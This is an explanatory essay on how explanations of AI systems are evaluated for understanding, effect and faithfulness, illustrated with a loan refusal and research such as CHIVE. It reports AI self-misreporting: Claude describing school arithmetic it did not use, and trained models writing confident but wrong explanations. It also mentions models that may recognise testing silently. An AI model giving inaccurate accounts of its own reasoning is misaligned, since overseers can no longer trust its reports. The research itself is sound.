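# Three tests of an AI explanation: correct understanding, intended effect and faithfulness to the model

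## AI explanations and the three tests

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why or how the system behaves as it does. It can be a heatmap laid over an X-ray, a sentence that gives the reason for a refused loan, or a diagram of the parts inside a language model that produce a certain answer. The research field is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability. People need explanations for different purposes. A developer may be looking for a bug, while a customer who was refused a loan mostly wants to know what to do next.

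An explanation can succeed in three ways. Its audience (the person who receives it, or an AI agent standing in for that person) can end up with correct beliefs about the system. People who act on it can get the result they wanted. And it can accurately describe the computation that produced the output. An explanation can succeed in one of these ways and fail in another, and each kind of success needs its own kind of evidence. The three are easy to confuse because in a good case they all happen at once.

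### Why nobody can simply read a trained model

A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The input (a loan application, an image, a piece of text) becomes a list of numbers, the model combines these with its weights through successive layers of arithmetic, and the last layer gives the output. A training program sets the weights by running the model on many examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developers choose the data and the training procedure but not the rule the function ends up following, and often they don't know what that rule is.

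Language models are hard to explain even when their parameters are public. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published all 2.8 trillion parameters of its language model Kimi K3 for anyone to download (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Anyone with enough hardware can repeat every multiplication the model performs. But a single parameter means very little on its own, because its contribution depends on all the others around it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

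Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found that it uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its exact last digit, and combines them to get 95. When they asked Claude how it had got the answer, it instead described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic by itself. At the time, their method captured only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and a person needed hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

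Small models are easier to understand. A scoring formula with six weights, for example, fits on an index card. But Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that someone still has to say what the weights mean and how they interact, so there is always an explanation between the model and the person. That seems right, and it means that even a simple model's explanation needs to be evaluated.

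### The main kinds of explanation

Five kinds come up again and again:

- A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output: so much for income, so much for length of employment. On an image, the scores make a heatmap.
- A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give the example of a rejected borrower who would have got the loan with $200 more income.
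- A written reason is an explanation in ordinary language, often from the model itself. The best-known sort is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer.
- A sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, which people then try to label ("French text", say).
- A circuit is a subset of the model's internal parts that, according to the researchers who found it, carries out a particular task.

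Attributions and counterfactuals relate a model's inputs to its outputs without describing the computation in between. Sparse autoencoder features and circuits are claims about that computation. Chain of thought differs from both because the text is part of the process (the model reads its own earlier words as it goes on) and also looks like a report on the process. How good a report it could ever be is an open question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does not settle whether a language model has a single "thinking route" for a text to recover, or whether any text is a partial projection of computation spread more widely through the model.

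### Three relations

Each test compares the explanation with something different.

An explanation passes the understanding test if its audience now holds correct beliefs about the model, as shown by what they can predict or answer. A feeling of understanding doesn't count. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly distinguish perceived understanding, measured by questionnaire, from actual understanding, measured by checking what people know. A common check is simulatability, or how much the explanation improves people's predictions of the model's outputs.

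An explanation passes the effect test if acting on it, for example by cleaning up the training data or overruling the model's advice, produces the intended result. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) count a decision as an action only if people would not have made it otherwise, which requires a comparison with what would have happened without the explanation.

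The faithfulness test concerns only the relation between an explanation and the model. An explanation can be faithful even if nobody reads it or the model's reasons are bad. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy", and only the first is about the model. A faithful explanation may well sound absurd. If it does, Pinto and Paquette note, that is evidence of a fault in the model. In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg urged researchers to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems.

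### A refused loan

Suppose a lender trains a neural network on its past loans, and the network learns one simple rule, which is to refuse anyone with more than three credit inquiries in the past six months. (An inquiry is a record that a lender checked someone's credit report because they applied for credit.) The network refuses an applicant with five inquiries, and the applicant asks why.

The case is invented, but the possible answers are realistic. *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of sample refusal letters from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, includes a checklist with boxes for "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report".

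The lender could give the applicant a printout of the model's weights. This would be completely faithful, because the printout is the model, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar problem after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently intelligible explanation, but it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Experts might get more from the printout. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the judgment, objects that experts could have condensed the formula into something consumers can follow, but that they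 need the formula to do it. The same printout can therefore fail the understanding test with one reader and go some way towards passing it with another, even though its faithfulness doesn't change.

The lender could instead say "Your income is too low". This is clear, and the applicant has no reason to doubt it, but it is false, so it fails the faithfulness test. It also fails the understanding test, which is easier to miss because the applicant does understand the sentence. The sentence gives the applicant a wrong idea of how the model works, so they would wrongly predict its decision for someone with a large salary and five inquiries.

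An applicant who acts on the false explanation by taking a second job and reapplying next month will be refused again, with one more inquiry on the report. But if finding better-paid work takes seven months, the old inquiries will have fallen outside the six-month window and the model will approve the loan, so the applicant will probably think the explanation was excellent advice.

The third answer, "Too many recent inquiries", is clear and true, but how much the applicant learns from it depends on the detail. The CFPB rules require a lender to name the factors it actually used, not just tick the closest reason on a form, but the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. By the same standard, "number of recent inquiries" would be enough, but an applicant who reads only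 that doesn't know that the limit is three in six months.

Suppose the lender gives both numbers, so the applicant can predict every decision the model will make. The applicant waits six months and applies again, but is refused because the lender has since replaced the model with one that follows a different rule. The explanation was faithful and the applicant understood the old model correctly, but the unstated assumption that the same model would still be in use was false. The result of the effect test depends on many circumstances like this, which are irrelevant to the other two tests.

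### Where the distinction comes from

Most researchers still use a classification that predates these three tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), where they complained that evaluation at the time rested on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". It has three levels, from specific evaluations that take the most resources to general ones that take the least.

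Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. If the explanations are for doctors, doctors use them to make diagnoses, and the researcher might check whether they catch more errors. This is close to the effect test. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task.

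Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. It partly overlaps with the understanding test. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they say what change to the input would produce a different output. Both designs test participants' beliefs about the model. In binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and choose the better one. This measures plausibility, and an explanation such as "Your income is too low" might score very well.

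Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, and it causes most of the confusion. In the 2017 paper, its measures are formal proxies for explanation quality, such as sparsity (how few features a model uses). They are most appropriate once human experiments have shown that people can follow that class of model, so the proxy stands in for human comprehension. Some later authors match functionally-grounded evaluation with the faithfulness test instead. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), for example, it "checks how well the explanation reflects the model". But a sparse explanation can still be false. "Your income is too low" mentions a single feature, but that feature may not be the reason for the model's decision.

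That leaves faithfulness without a level of its own. Pinto and Paquette, who tried to fit it into the 2017 scheme, concluded that functional measures make it hard to claim anything about faithfulness. They put it under the simulation tasks instead, reasoning that people can only predict the model accurately if the explanation is faithful. But a wrong rule that happens to agree with the model on the test cases would also produce accurate predictions. The scheme may lack a level for faithfulness partly because many of the models under discussion in 2017 were short rule lists and sparse linear formulas, where the explanation is more or less the model itself.

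Speith and Langer (2023) came closer in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They objected that the 2017 levels sort evaluation methods by how researchers carry them out, and proposed sorting them by what they target. In their account, an explanation method provides explanatory information, which helps people understand. That understanding then helps to satisfy what they call desiderata, the wider goals, such as fairness or trust, that made someone ask for an explanation. An evaluation can look at any of these steps.

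This lines up with the three tests better than the 2017 levels do, but each group is a mixture:

- Methods that target the information include fidelity, which is roughly the faithfulness test. They also include satisfaction questionnaires, where people rate from 1 to 5 whether an explanation has enough detail. A faithful explanation and a pleasing one can both score well here, for unrelated reasons.
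- Methods that target understanding include quizzing people about the model, which belongs to the understanding test. But the group also takes in asking people whether they feel they understand, and simply measuring the size of the model. Speith and Langer themselves call these only partly reliable, since some large models are easier to follow than small ones and people can have an illusion of understanding.
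- Methods that target the wider goals include debugging and the joint performance of human and machine, which fit the effect test. Self-reported trust is in the same group and fits it badly. Trust can rise just because an explanation makes it look as if the output had a justification.

The order of the steps is also a hypothesis. Researchers who evaluate the wider goals assume that a successful explanation works by improving understanding. Speith and Langer remark that researchers rarely test this assumption.

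Since then the vocabulary has, if anything, grown. According to Stumpf and colleagues, Speith reported at the 2025 seminar that 160 publications had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven surveys, lists as one recurring problem that researchers introduce metrics without saying which property they are supposed to measure. Tests on people remain scarce. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes evaluation without humans as the dominant approach and cites a review of 381 papers in which only 5% explicitly focused on deeper evaluation of the methods. There is some agreement that the properties are distinct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, treats faithfulness and human usefulness as different quantities and does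 not assume that either covers the other.

The tests measure different things, but Orgad and colleagues think that success on one can be evidence of success on another. They want researchers to judge interpretability work by the actions it makes possible, partly because success in practice is evidence that a finding reflects genuine model behaviour and is not an artifact of the analysis. That inference can go wrong, as it does for the applicant who spent seven months finding a better job and then got the loan. A comparison group would reveal the mistake in that case, because applicants who waited seven months with no raise would have got the loan too.

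## Correct understanding and how to measure it

Correct understanding means having beliefs about the model that prove accurate when someone uses them. The loan applicant who reads "Your income is too low" would probably say, sincerely, that they understand the refusal, but their confidence doesn't show that their beliefs about the model are correct.

### The feeling of understanding

The feeling of understanding can even be misleading. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), explanations that participants found easy to understand led to good answers about what was stated but poor answers about what was left unspecified. Participants found a description of the model's architecture hard to understand and, surprisingly, lacking in detail. People probably fill in the gaps when an explanation is easy. Someone who reads "Too many recent inquiries" may assume that a high salary would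 have made up for them, although the explanation doesn't mention salary.

According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, people consistently lower their rating of their own understanding when asked to apply it. Psychologists call the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. The survey also describes a case where explanations of models with a readable rule improved what people knew without significantly changing how much they thought they knew.

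Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, want to exclude self-reports because a questionnaire can't distinguish feeling that you understand from actually understanding. That seems right for a test of correct understanding. The distinction also matters in practice. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) repeats a warning that plausible but unfaithful explanations can leave users with a faulty picture of a system and too much trust in it.

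### A picture without contradictions

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes a person's understanding of an AI as a mental model, which is their hypothesis about how the AI's behaviour came about. An explanation succeeds if this mental model is coherent, meaning that further observations of the AI don't contradict it. For example, a child who believes that a ball still exists under a cup has a coherent theory, because lifting the cup reveals the ball.

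The main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed a hidden bump threw the car off the road. Someone who has understood this expects that the car would have read the sign correctly with a clean camera, and that without the bump it would still have been speeding but would not have crashed. The account is testable because either expectation could turn out to be wrong.

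Jacovi and colleagues deliberately leave correctness out of the definition. They think an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful is probably unattainable, and they point out that people accept each other's explanations without any guarantee. Faithfulness helps produce coherence but isn't required for it. An explanation is correct enough if a sufficient search finds no contradiction, and they leave it to society or regulators to decide how large that search should be. A contradiction isn't a failure, since the person can revise their understanding and continue.

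A coherent picture is weak evidence of correct understanding unless someone has searched hard for cases that contradict it. Suppose that most of the lender's applicants with many inquiries also have low incomes. The belief that income decides the outcome could then fit hundreds of observed decisions and fail only when a well-paid applicant with five inquiries turns up.

### Abilities in using the system

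Speith and colleagues define understanding by what a person can do. They group these abilities into six clusters and illustrate them with an AI system that ranks job applicants.

| Ability | In the hiring example | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | The manager reads the output as "April is ranked 10th" | Seldom; most studies choose people who already know the format |
| Assessing | April judges whether a protected attribute led to her rejection | People choose between equally accurate classifiers that work differently |
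| Predicting | A consultant foresees that April will rank well | People work out a decision tree's output for a new input |
| Intervening | April adds information that she knows will raise her rank | People name the values to change so that the output flips |
| Explaining | The manager says which features drove the ranking | People find the source of a classifier's failure |
| Designing | A developer specifies a system that meets set requirements | Speith and colleagues know of no experiment |

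The clusters run roughly from easy to demanding, with intervening and explaining on the same level, but people don't always acquire them in that order. Someone who doesn't know the field might be able to explain how a system reached an output but not be able to judge whether the output was appropriate. Intervening is close to the effect test, but naming the right change shows understanding even if April doesn't get her interview, which also depends on many other things.

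One objection is that people can fake abilities by repeating an explanation they don't understand, or by guessing the output when only two are possible. Speith and colleagues reply that this doesn't count as explaining or predicting, and that a careful experiment can detect it by asking people to put the explanation in other words or to predict the output for a range of altered cases. They concede that a philosopher with a more demanding idea of understanding may still regard every such test as a fallible proxy.

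In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez also treats understanding as success in use, particularly the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different. Páez recommends surrogate models, which are simple stand-ins for a complicated original, such as a short decision tree. Because a surrogate is simpler than the original, it is always false in places, but it can be "true enough" for its user's purposes. Páez is much less keen on explanations of single outputs, because people can learn from them how to change an output but not why the change works.

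Páez cites some evidence for this from a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues. Participants tried to identify the factor that had decided a system's advice and to predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactual explanations helped with neither task. Rules helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice, so a researcher who ran only one of the tests would have judged the rules differently depending on which one they chose.

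The same result can be described in quite different ways. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* lists a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues as showing that heatmaps have a positive effect on understanding. Páez quotes the same study's statement that the maps gave "very limited help" in anticipating outputs for new images. Both descriptions can be accurate if the heatmaps improved understanding only slightly.

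### What people assume before they see an explanation

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people expect an AI to decide as they would themselves, and that they interpret an explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. Jacovi and colleagues similarly describe people filling in whatever an explanation omits by imagining how they would have acted in the system's place.

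Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, each with two possible labels. Participants had to say which label an image classifier had chosen. It had chosen correctly on only 30. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw heatmaps of the regions that had influenced the classifier. Two other groups (65 and 72 people after exclusions) drew around the regions they considered important for one label or the other. These drawings represent the explanations that people themselves would have given.

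The theory combines these measurements with Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x)

Here x is the photograph, e the heatmap and c a label, and the sum runs over both labels. P(c | x) is the share of people in the first group who expected label c without any heatmap. The term p(e | c, x) falls exponentially as the heatmap becomes less like the drawings for label c. The rate of this fall is the only number Yang and colleagues adjusted to fit the data. P(c | e, x) is how strongly someone who has seen the heatmap should expect label c.

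Suppose, with invented numbers, that before seeing the heatmap 30% of people expect the classifier to output "quill" and 70% expect "toaster". The heatmap looks so much like the drawings for "quill" that this term is four times as large for "quill" as for "toaster". The theory predicts that 4 × 0.3 / (4 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7), or about 63%, will expect "quill" after seeing it.

Without heatmaps, participants expected the classifier to be right 73% of the time, but it was right only 34% of the time. Heatmaps improved their predictions by about 14 percentage points on the photographs the classifier got wrong and made them slightly worse on the ones it got right. The average gain was 8 points, but heatmaps made predictions worse on 33 of the 89 photographs.

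The theory's predictions correlated strongly with people's answers across images (a rank correlation of 0.86). Some of that correlation is built in, because the formula includes the first group's answers. The fairer comparison is with a version that ignores the heatmap, which the full theory beat by a modest but statistically significant margin. The 73% figure is more ambiguous. These photographs are easy for people, so participants would make the same prediction whether they expected the model to agree with them or to be usually right. Either way, people will predict the model well without an explanation if a study tests them mainly on cases where the model behaves sensibly.

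### Questions and predictions

The simplest measure is a set of comprehension questions, such as "Does the model take income into account?" They are easy to use, and a researcher can aim them at a particular misunderstanding. But if they cover only what the explanation stated, they test reading and memory. The questions about unspecified information in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* were revealing because they went beyond what the explanation stated.

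A more demanding measure has people predict the model's outputs. High accuracy proves little by itself, since people may have guessed from the input, so the usual score subtracts what they achieve unaided:

simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Accuracy here means agreement with the model, even where the model is wrong. Suppose participants read 100 loan applications and correctly predict 60 of the model's decisions without explanations and 85 with them. The explanations' simulatability score is the difference, 25 percentage points. A negative score means the explanations misled people.

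### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can score well on this measure without teaching participants anything about the network, by stating the decision. If each explanation is "We refused you because you do not meet our criteria" or "We approved you because you do", participants will predict all 100 decisions correctly and the score will be 40 points.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) counts an explanation as leaking the answer if a language model can recover the answer from the explanation alone. By that measure, about 85% of human-written explanations leaked in a dataset of commonsense questions, and about 97% leaked in a dataset of judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. So leakage doesn't by itself make an explanation bad. For example, it is hard to explain why a marathon runner might suffer exhaustion without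 mentioning exhaustion.

To correct for this, they computed the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then averaged the two gains equally, regardless of group size. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 60% to 100%, while the other 20 lower it from 60% to 55%. The ordinary score is 31 points, and the adjusted score is (40 − 5) / 2, or 17.5. The adjustment reduces the weight of the leaking explanations from 80% to 50%, but their 40-point gain still raises the score. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) objects that it is unclear how averaging solves the problem when trivial explanations leak the answer.

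That paper's solution is to withhold explanations during the test. The audience sees them while learning about the model, then has to predict new outputs without them. Otherwise, according to the paper, a system trained to communicate could score perfectly by learning to produce a full stop as its explanation for every positive case and a comma for every negative one.

A third approach keeps the explanation but changes the input. Participants see the original application, the decision and the explanation, then predict the decision on an edited application. This measure is called counterfactual simulatability. Participants already know the original decision, so repeating it would not show that they understood the explanation.

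Suppose a researcher alters the applications of 50 refused applicants who have five inquiries each. For 25 of them, she cuts the inquiries to two, and the network approves the loan. For the other 25, she doubles the income, and the network still refuses. Suppose also that people who see no explanation correctly predict half of these 50 decisions.

| Explanation of the refusal | Gain on the original inputs | Gain on the altered inputs |
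|---|---|---|
| "You do not meet our criteria" | +40 points | 0 |
| "Your income is too low" | +40 points | −50 points |
| "You have more than three inquiries in six months" | +40 points | +50 points |

The three explanations are equally good on the original inputs because each reveals the refusal, but the false reason misleads people every time on the altered inputs.

The choice of edits matters, though. If the researcher changed only details that the network ignores, the audience could do well by predicting that nothing would change. The audience can also assume that the model will be right. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) use a language model as the audience and warn it that predicting the correct answer will not work because the model whose answers it is predicting makes mistakes.

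Fluent wording does not make up for missing information in an explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth turned feature attributions into sentences and had an AI judge predict a model's answers to altered questions. Plain template sentences that pointed to the most important sentence of the input helped the judge considerably more than fluent rewrites did.

### CHIVE

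Most tests with altered inputs have used narrow set-ups, typically a hint that the researcher inserts into a question. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted behaviour that nobody had arranged. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), searches ordinary conversations for odd behaviour by language models and then experiments on the prompts to find out what caused it. It works in four stages:

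1. It runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses, flags surprising behaviour and writes a yes/no question that settles whether a given response shows it.
3. An Opus agent runs 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the yes/no question for every response.
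4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE keeps only the well-supported investigations.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and this kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

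The other experiments narrowed down the cause. Gemma was wrong about 57% of the time when the parameters were named "upper" and "lower", so other names that suggest a range also cause errors. Replacing only one of the two names removed most of the errors. Showing the function without the rest of the script barely changed the error rate, and even with a comment explaining what the two parameters did, the rate was still about 73%.

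Karvonen and colleagues use measured outcomes as the truth rather than the agent's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it moved it by 15 or less. They discard everything in between, so a label rarely depends on chance variation across 30 responses. The false claims are hard to spot because they come from hypotheses that the agent thought worth testing. The researchers also removed claims with vague causes, edits that didn't reproduce or edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

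### No uplift from three tools

The first use of these claims was to find out whether interpretability tools improve anyone's understanding. The audience was an AI agent that read the conversation and a claim and gave the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also consult a tool up to five times. All three tools read the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes each piece of text:

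- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features at a given point, with their labels.

The score is AUROC, the probability that the agent rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The results for Gemma were:

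| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped Gemini, and two made it markedly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, for the unfiltered claims and for different limits on tool use. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. They had helped to build two of the three tools, so they probably didn't want this result.

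The tools did affect the agent's verdicts. The natural-language autoencoder changed the agent's verdict on 10% to 16% of claims, usually towards "this edit won't matter". These changes lowered the agent's accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

The tool outputs lacked the link between cause and behaviour. They usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent concluded that Gemma had chosen the channel for its fame and that changing the default would make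 no difference. The agent had got the claim right without the descriptions.

The same kinds of tools have helped agents uncover behaviours that researchers planted in a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour shows up as something foreign to the conversation, whereas a natural cause is an ordinary part of the prompt. They leave open whether activations don't contain the causal link or current tools fail to extract it.

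The tools may be meant for coming up with hypotheses rather than choosing between them, but models can sometimes come up with the same hypotheses without the tools. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without any tool, and in every case the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

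### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used the claims as training data. After the model under study responds, it is asked whether a particular edit would have changed what it did. It answers yes or no, and training rewards the answer that the experiment supports. They trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 such claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000.

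Both improved substantially on new investigations, including some from a different source of conversations, and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript. They also improved on questions with an inserted hint, although their training included none. This matters because earlier gains had been narrow. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a method that Hase and Potts tested gained 35 points on questions with hints but only 2 on more general ones.

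To test whether the models had learned to introspect, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there is no sign that either used private knowledge of its own workings. A simpler explanation is that both learned from thousands of examples how the model they were predicting tends to behave.

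Training the models to write full explanations went less well. Only the larger model got better at saying when a hint had swayed it. When other AI models used these explanations to predict the effects of edits, the weaker ones did better than with the conversation alone, but the stronger ones did worse. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, and relying on them did more harm to the stronger models because their predictions were more accurate to begin with.

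### When an AI agent replaces the person

Nearly all of this evidence comes from AI audiences. They cost little to run and can work through thousands of cases, but a language model that plays the audience can often do the task already. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a short biography. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so always giving the correct answer would score 50%. Given only the task description and the class names, and none of the classifier's predictions, the language models still scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of its mistakes.

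Explanations could then add little. One method described "dentist" with words that are evidence for it, such as teeth and dentistry, and another with words that are evidence against it, such as professor and scholarship. The two methods had identical scores on that set of professions. The gains from explanations were clearer on hard tasks, such as telling annoyance from anger.

Poché and colleagues showed that leakage returns when the class names are hidden behind labels such as "Class_1", a step that is meant to make the audience rely on the explanation. They invented an explanation that only names the hidden class, and it beat every real method they tried. The language models they used as the audience had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so a stronger audience might behave differently.

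Yang and colleagues found that people take a similar shortcut, also starting from their own answer. But people and language models may start from different answers or misread an explanation in different ways. Language models also differ from each other. One of the four that Poché and colleagues tested reversed the pattern of the others, and in the CHIVE experiments the same tool outputs had little effect on GPT-5.5 but badly misled Gemini. Testing explanations on a language model also can't show whether a person would feel falsely confident, or would be willing to read up to 160 descriptions of activations for a single claim.

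Some researchers compare results from AI judges with results from people. Hase and colleagues compared their language model with human judges in two experiments, and Hong and Roth, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), ran their tests with both people and AI judges. Without such a comparison, a score from an AI judge shows only what an explanation did for that model. That may be enough if the explanation is meant for an automated auditor, but it is weak evidence of how well doctors or loan applicants would understand it.

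### Why the claim stops at behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a claim about a model's behaviour that anyone can test by changing the input, for example that renaming two parameters makes an error disappear. They exclude claims about the model's internal computation or the training data that produced the behaviour, because nobody knows the true internal causes and so there is nothing to check such claims against.

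The drop from 26 errors to 1 shows that Gemma's answer depended on the names, but not how. Gemma usually traced the arithmetic correctly and then gave the wrong range in its summary. The names might have distorted its reading of the function from the start, or Gemma might have worked out the right range internally and then written the familiar one. In its explanation, the agent claimed that the names overrode Gemma's mathematical reasoning, which the experiments don't establish. Someone who knows only that the names matter can still predict the effect of changing them, and so passes the understanding test on that point.

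The restriction also limits the method to behaviours whose cause someone can edit out of the prompt. Developers most want interpretability tools for cases where no such edit exists, such as when a model may have recognised that it was being tested but didn't write this in its output. Where the edit does exist, anyone with access to the model can run the edited prompt and doesn't need a prediction. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test is therefore only a stand-in for the harder cases, and they regard the tools' failure on it as a bad sign for those cases.

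## Intended effect as a decision problem

Whether an explanation has its intended effect depends on who acts on it and what they want. An applicant who learns that the network refuses anyone with more than three credit inquiries in six months can wait before reapplying. A developer can retrain the network without that input, and a regulator can check whether the rule shuts out people who were only comparing loan offers. But an applicant who needs the money this week can't use the explanation. So calling an explanation "useful" means little until someone specifies who acts, what they can do, what they are unsure about and how to score the result.

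### Actionable interpretability

In Orgad and colleagues' definition, interpretability work is actionable if what it finds out about a model guides actions that serve some goal beyond interpretability, such as making the model safer or more accurate. They treat this as a matter of degree, with two dimensions:

- Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" is near the bottom, and full implementation details are at the top.
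- Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps.

Orgad and colleagues' example of work that is neither concrete nor well tested as a recommendation for action is a 2021 finding by Geva and colleagues that certain layers of a language model behave like a lookup table. The finding recommended no particular action, but it led other researchers towards methods for editing what a model has stored, and some of those methods are both concrete and well tested. Other work proposes a concrete action without testing it. Orgad and colleagues give no example of an action that is well tested but vague, and it's hard to see how there could be one.

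Researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". They would rather know whether adjusting a model's sparse autoencoder features makes it refuse harmful requests more reliably than a well-written prompt does. They also want researchers to say who could act on a finding and how. Even people who care about the subject find this difficult. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered them not actionable enough.

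Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that this advice is still too loose. Even a seemingly concrete task, such as finding out whether a model learned from toxic comments, can mean many different things depending on what the auditor sees, how the researcher scores the answers and how common toxic training data is. Suppose that 95 of 100 models are clean. An auditor who always answers "clean" is right 95% of the time. An explanation that raises other auditors' accuracy from 80% to 90% helps them a lot, but they would still be more accurate if they ignored the models and always answered "clean".

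The criticism seems fair. Orgad and colleagues' two dimensions record whether someone has specified an action and tested it. They don't show how much the best possible explanation could have achieved on the same task, so a small improvement is hard to interpret.

### The parts of a decision problem

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) takes the missing parts from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Its main example is a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy, an invasive test for a disease.

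| Part | Meaning | In the biopsy case |
|---|---|---|
| State | The fact that matters and that the decision-maker doesn't know | Whether the patient has the disease |
| Actions | What the decision-maker can do | Biopsy or no biopsy |
| Utility | A score for each combination of action and state | 1 for a biopsy on an ill patient, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy one, 0.5 for no biopsy |
| Prior | The probability of each state before any information about the case | 0.4 for disease (an invented figure) |
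| Signal | What the decision-maker sees before choosing | The patient's data, a model's risk score and an explanation of the score |

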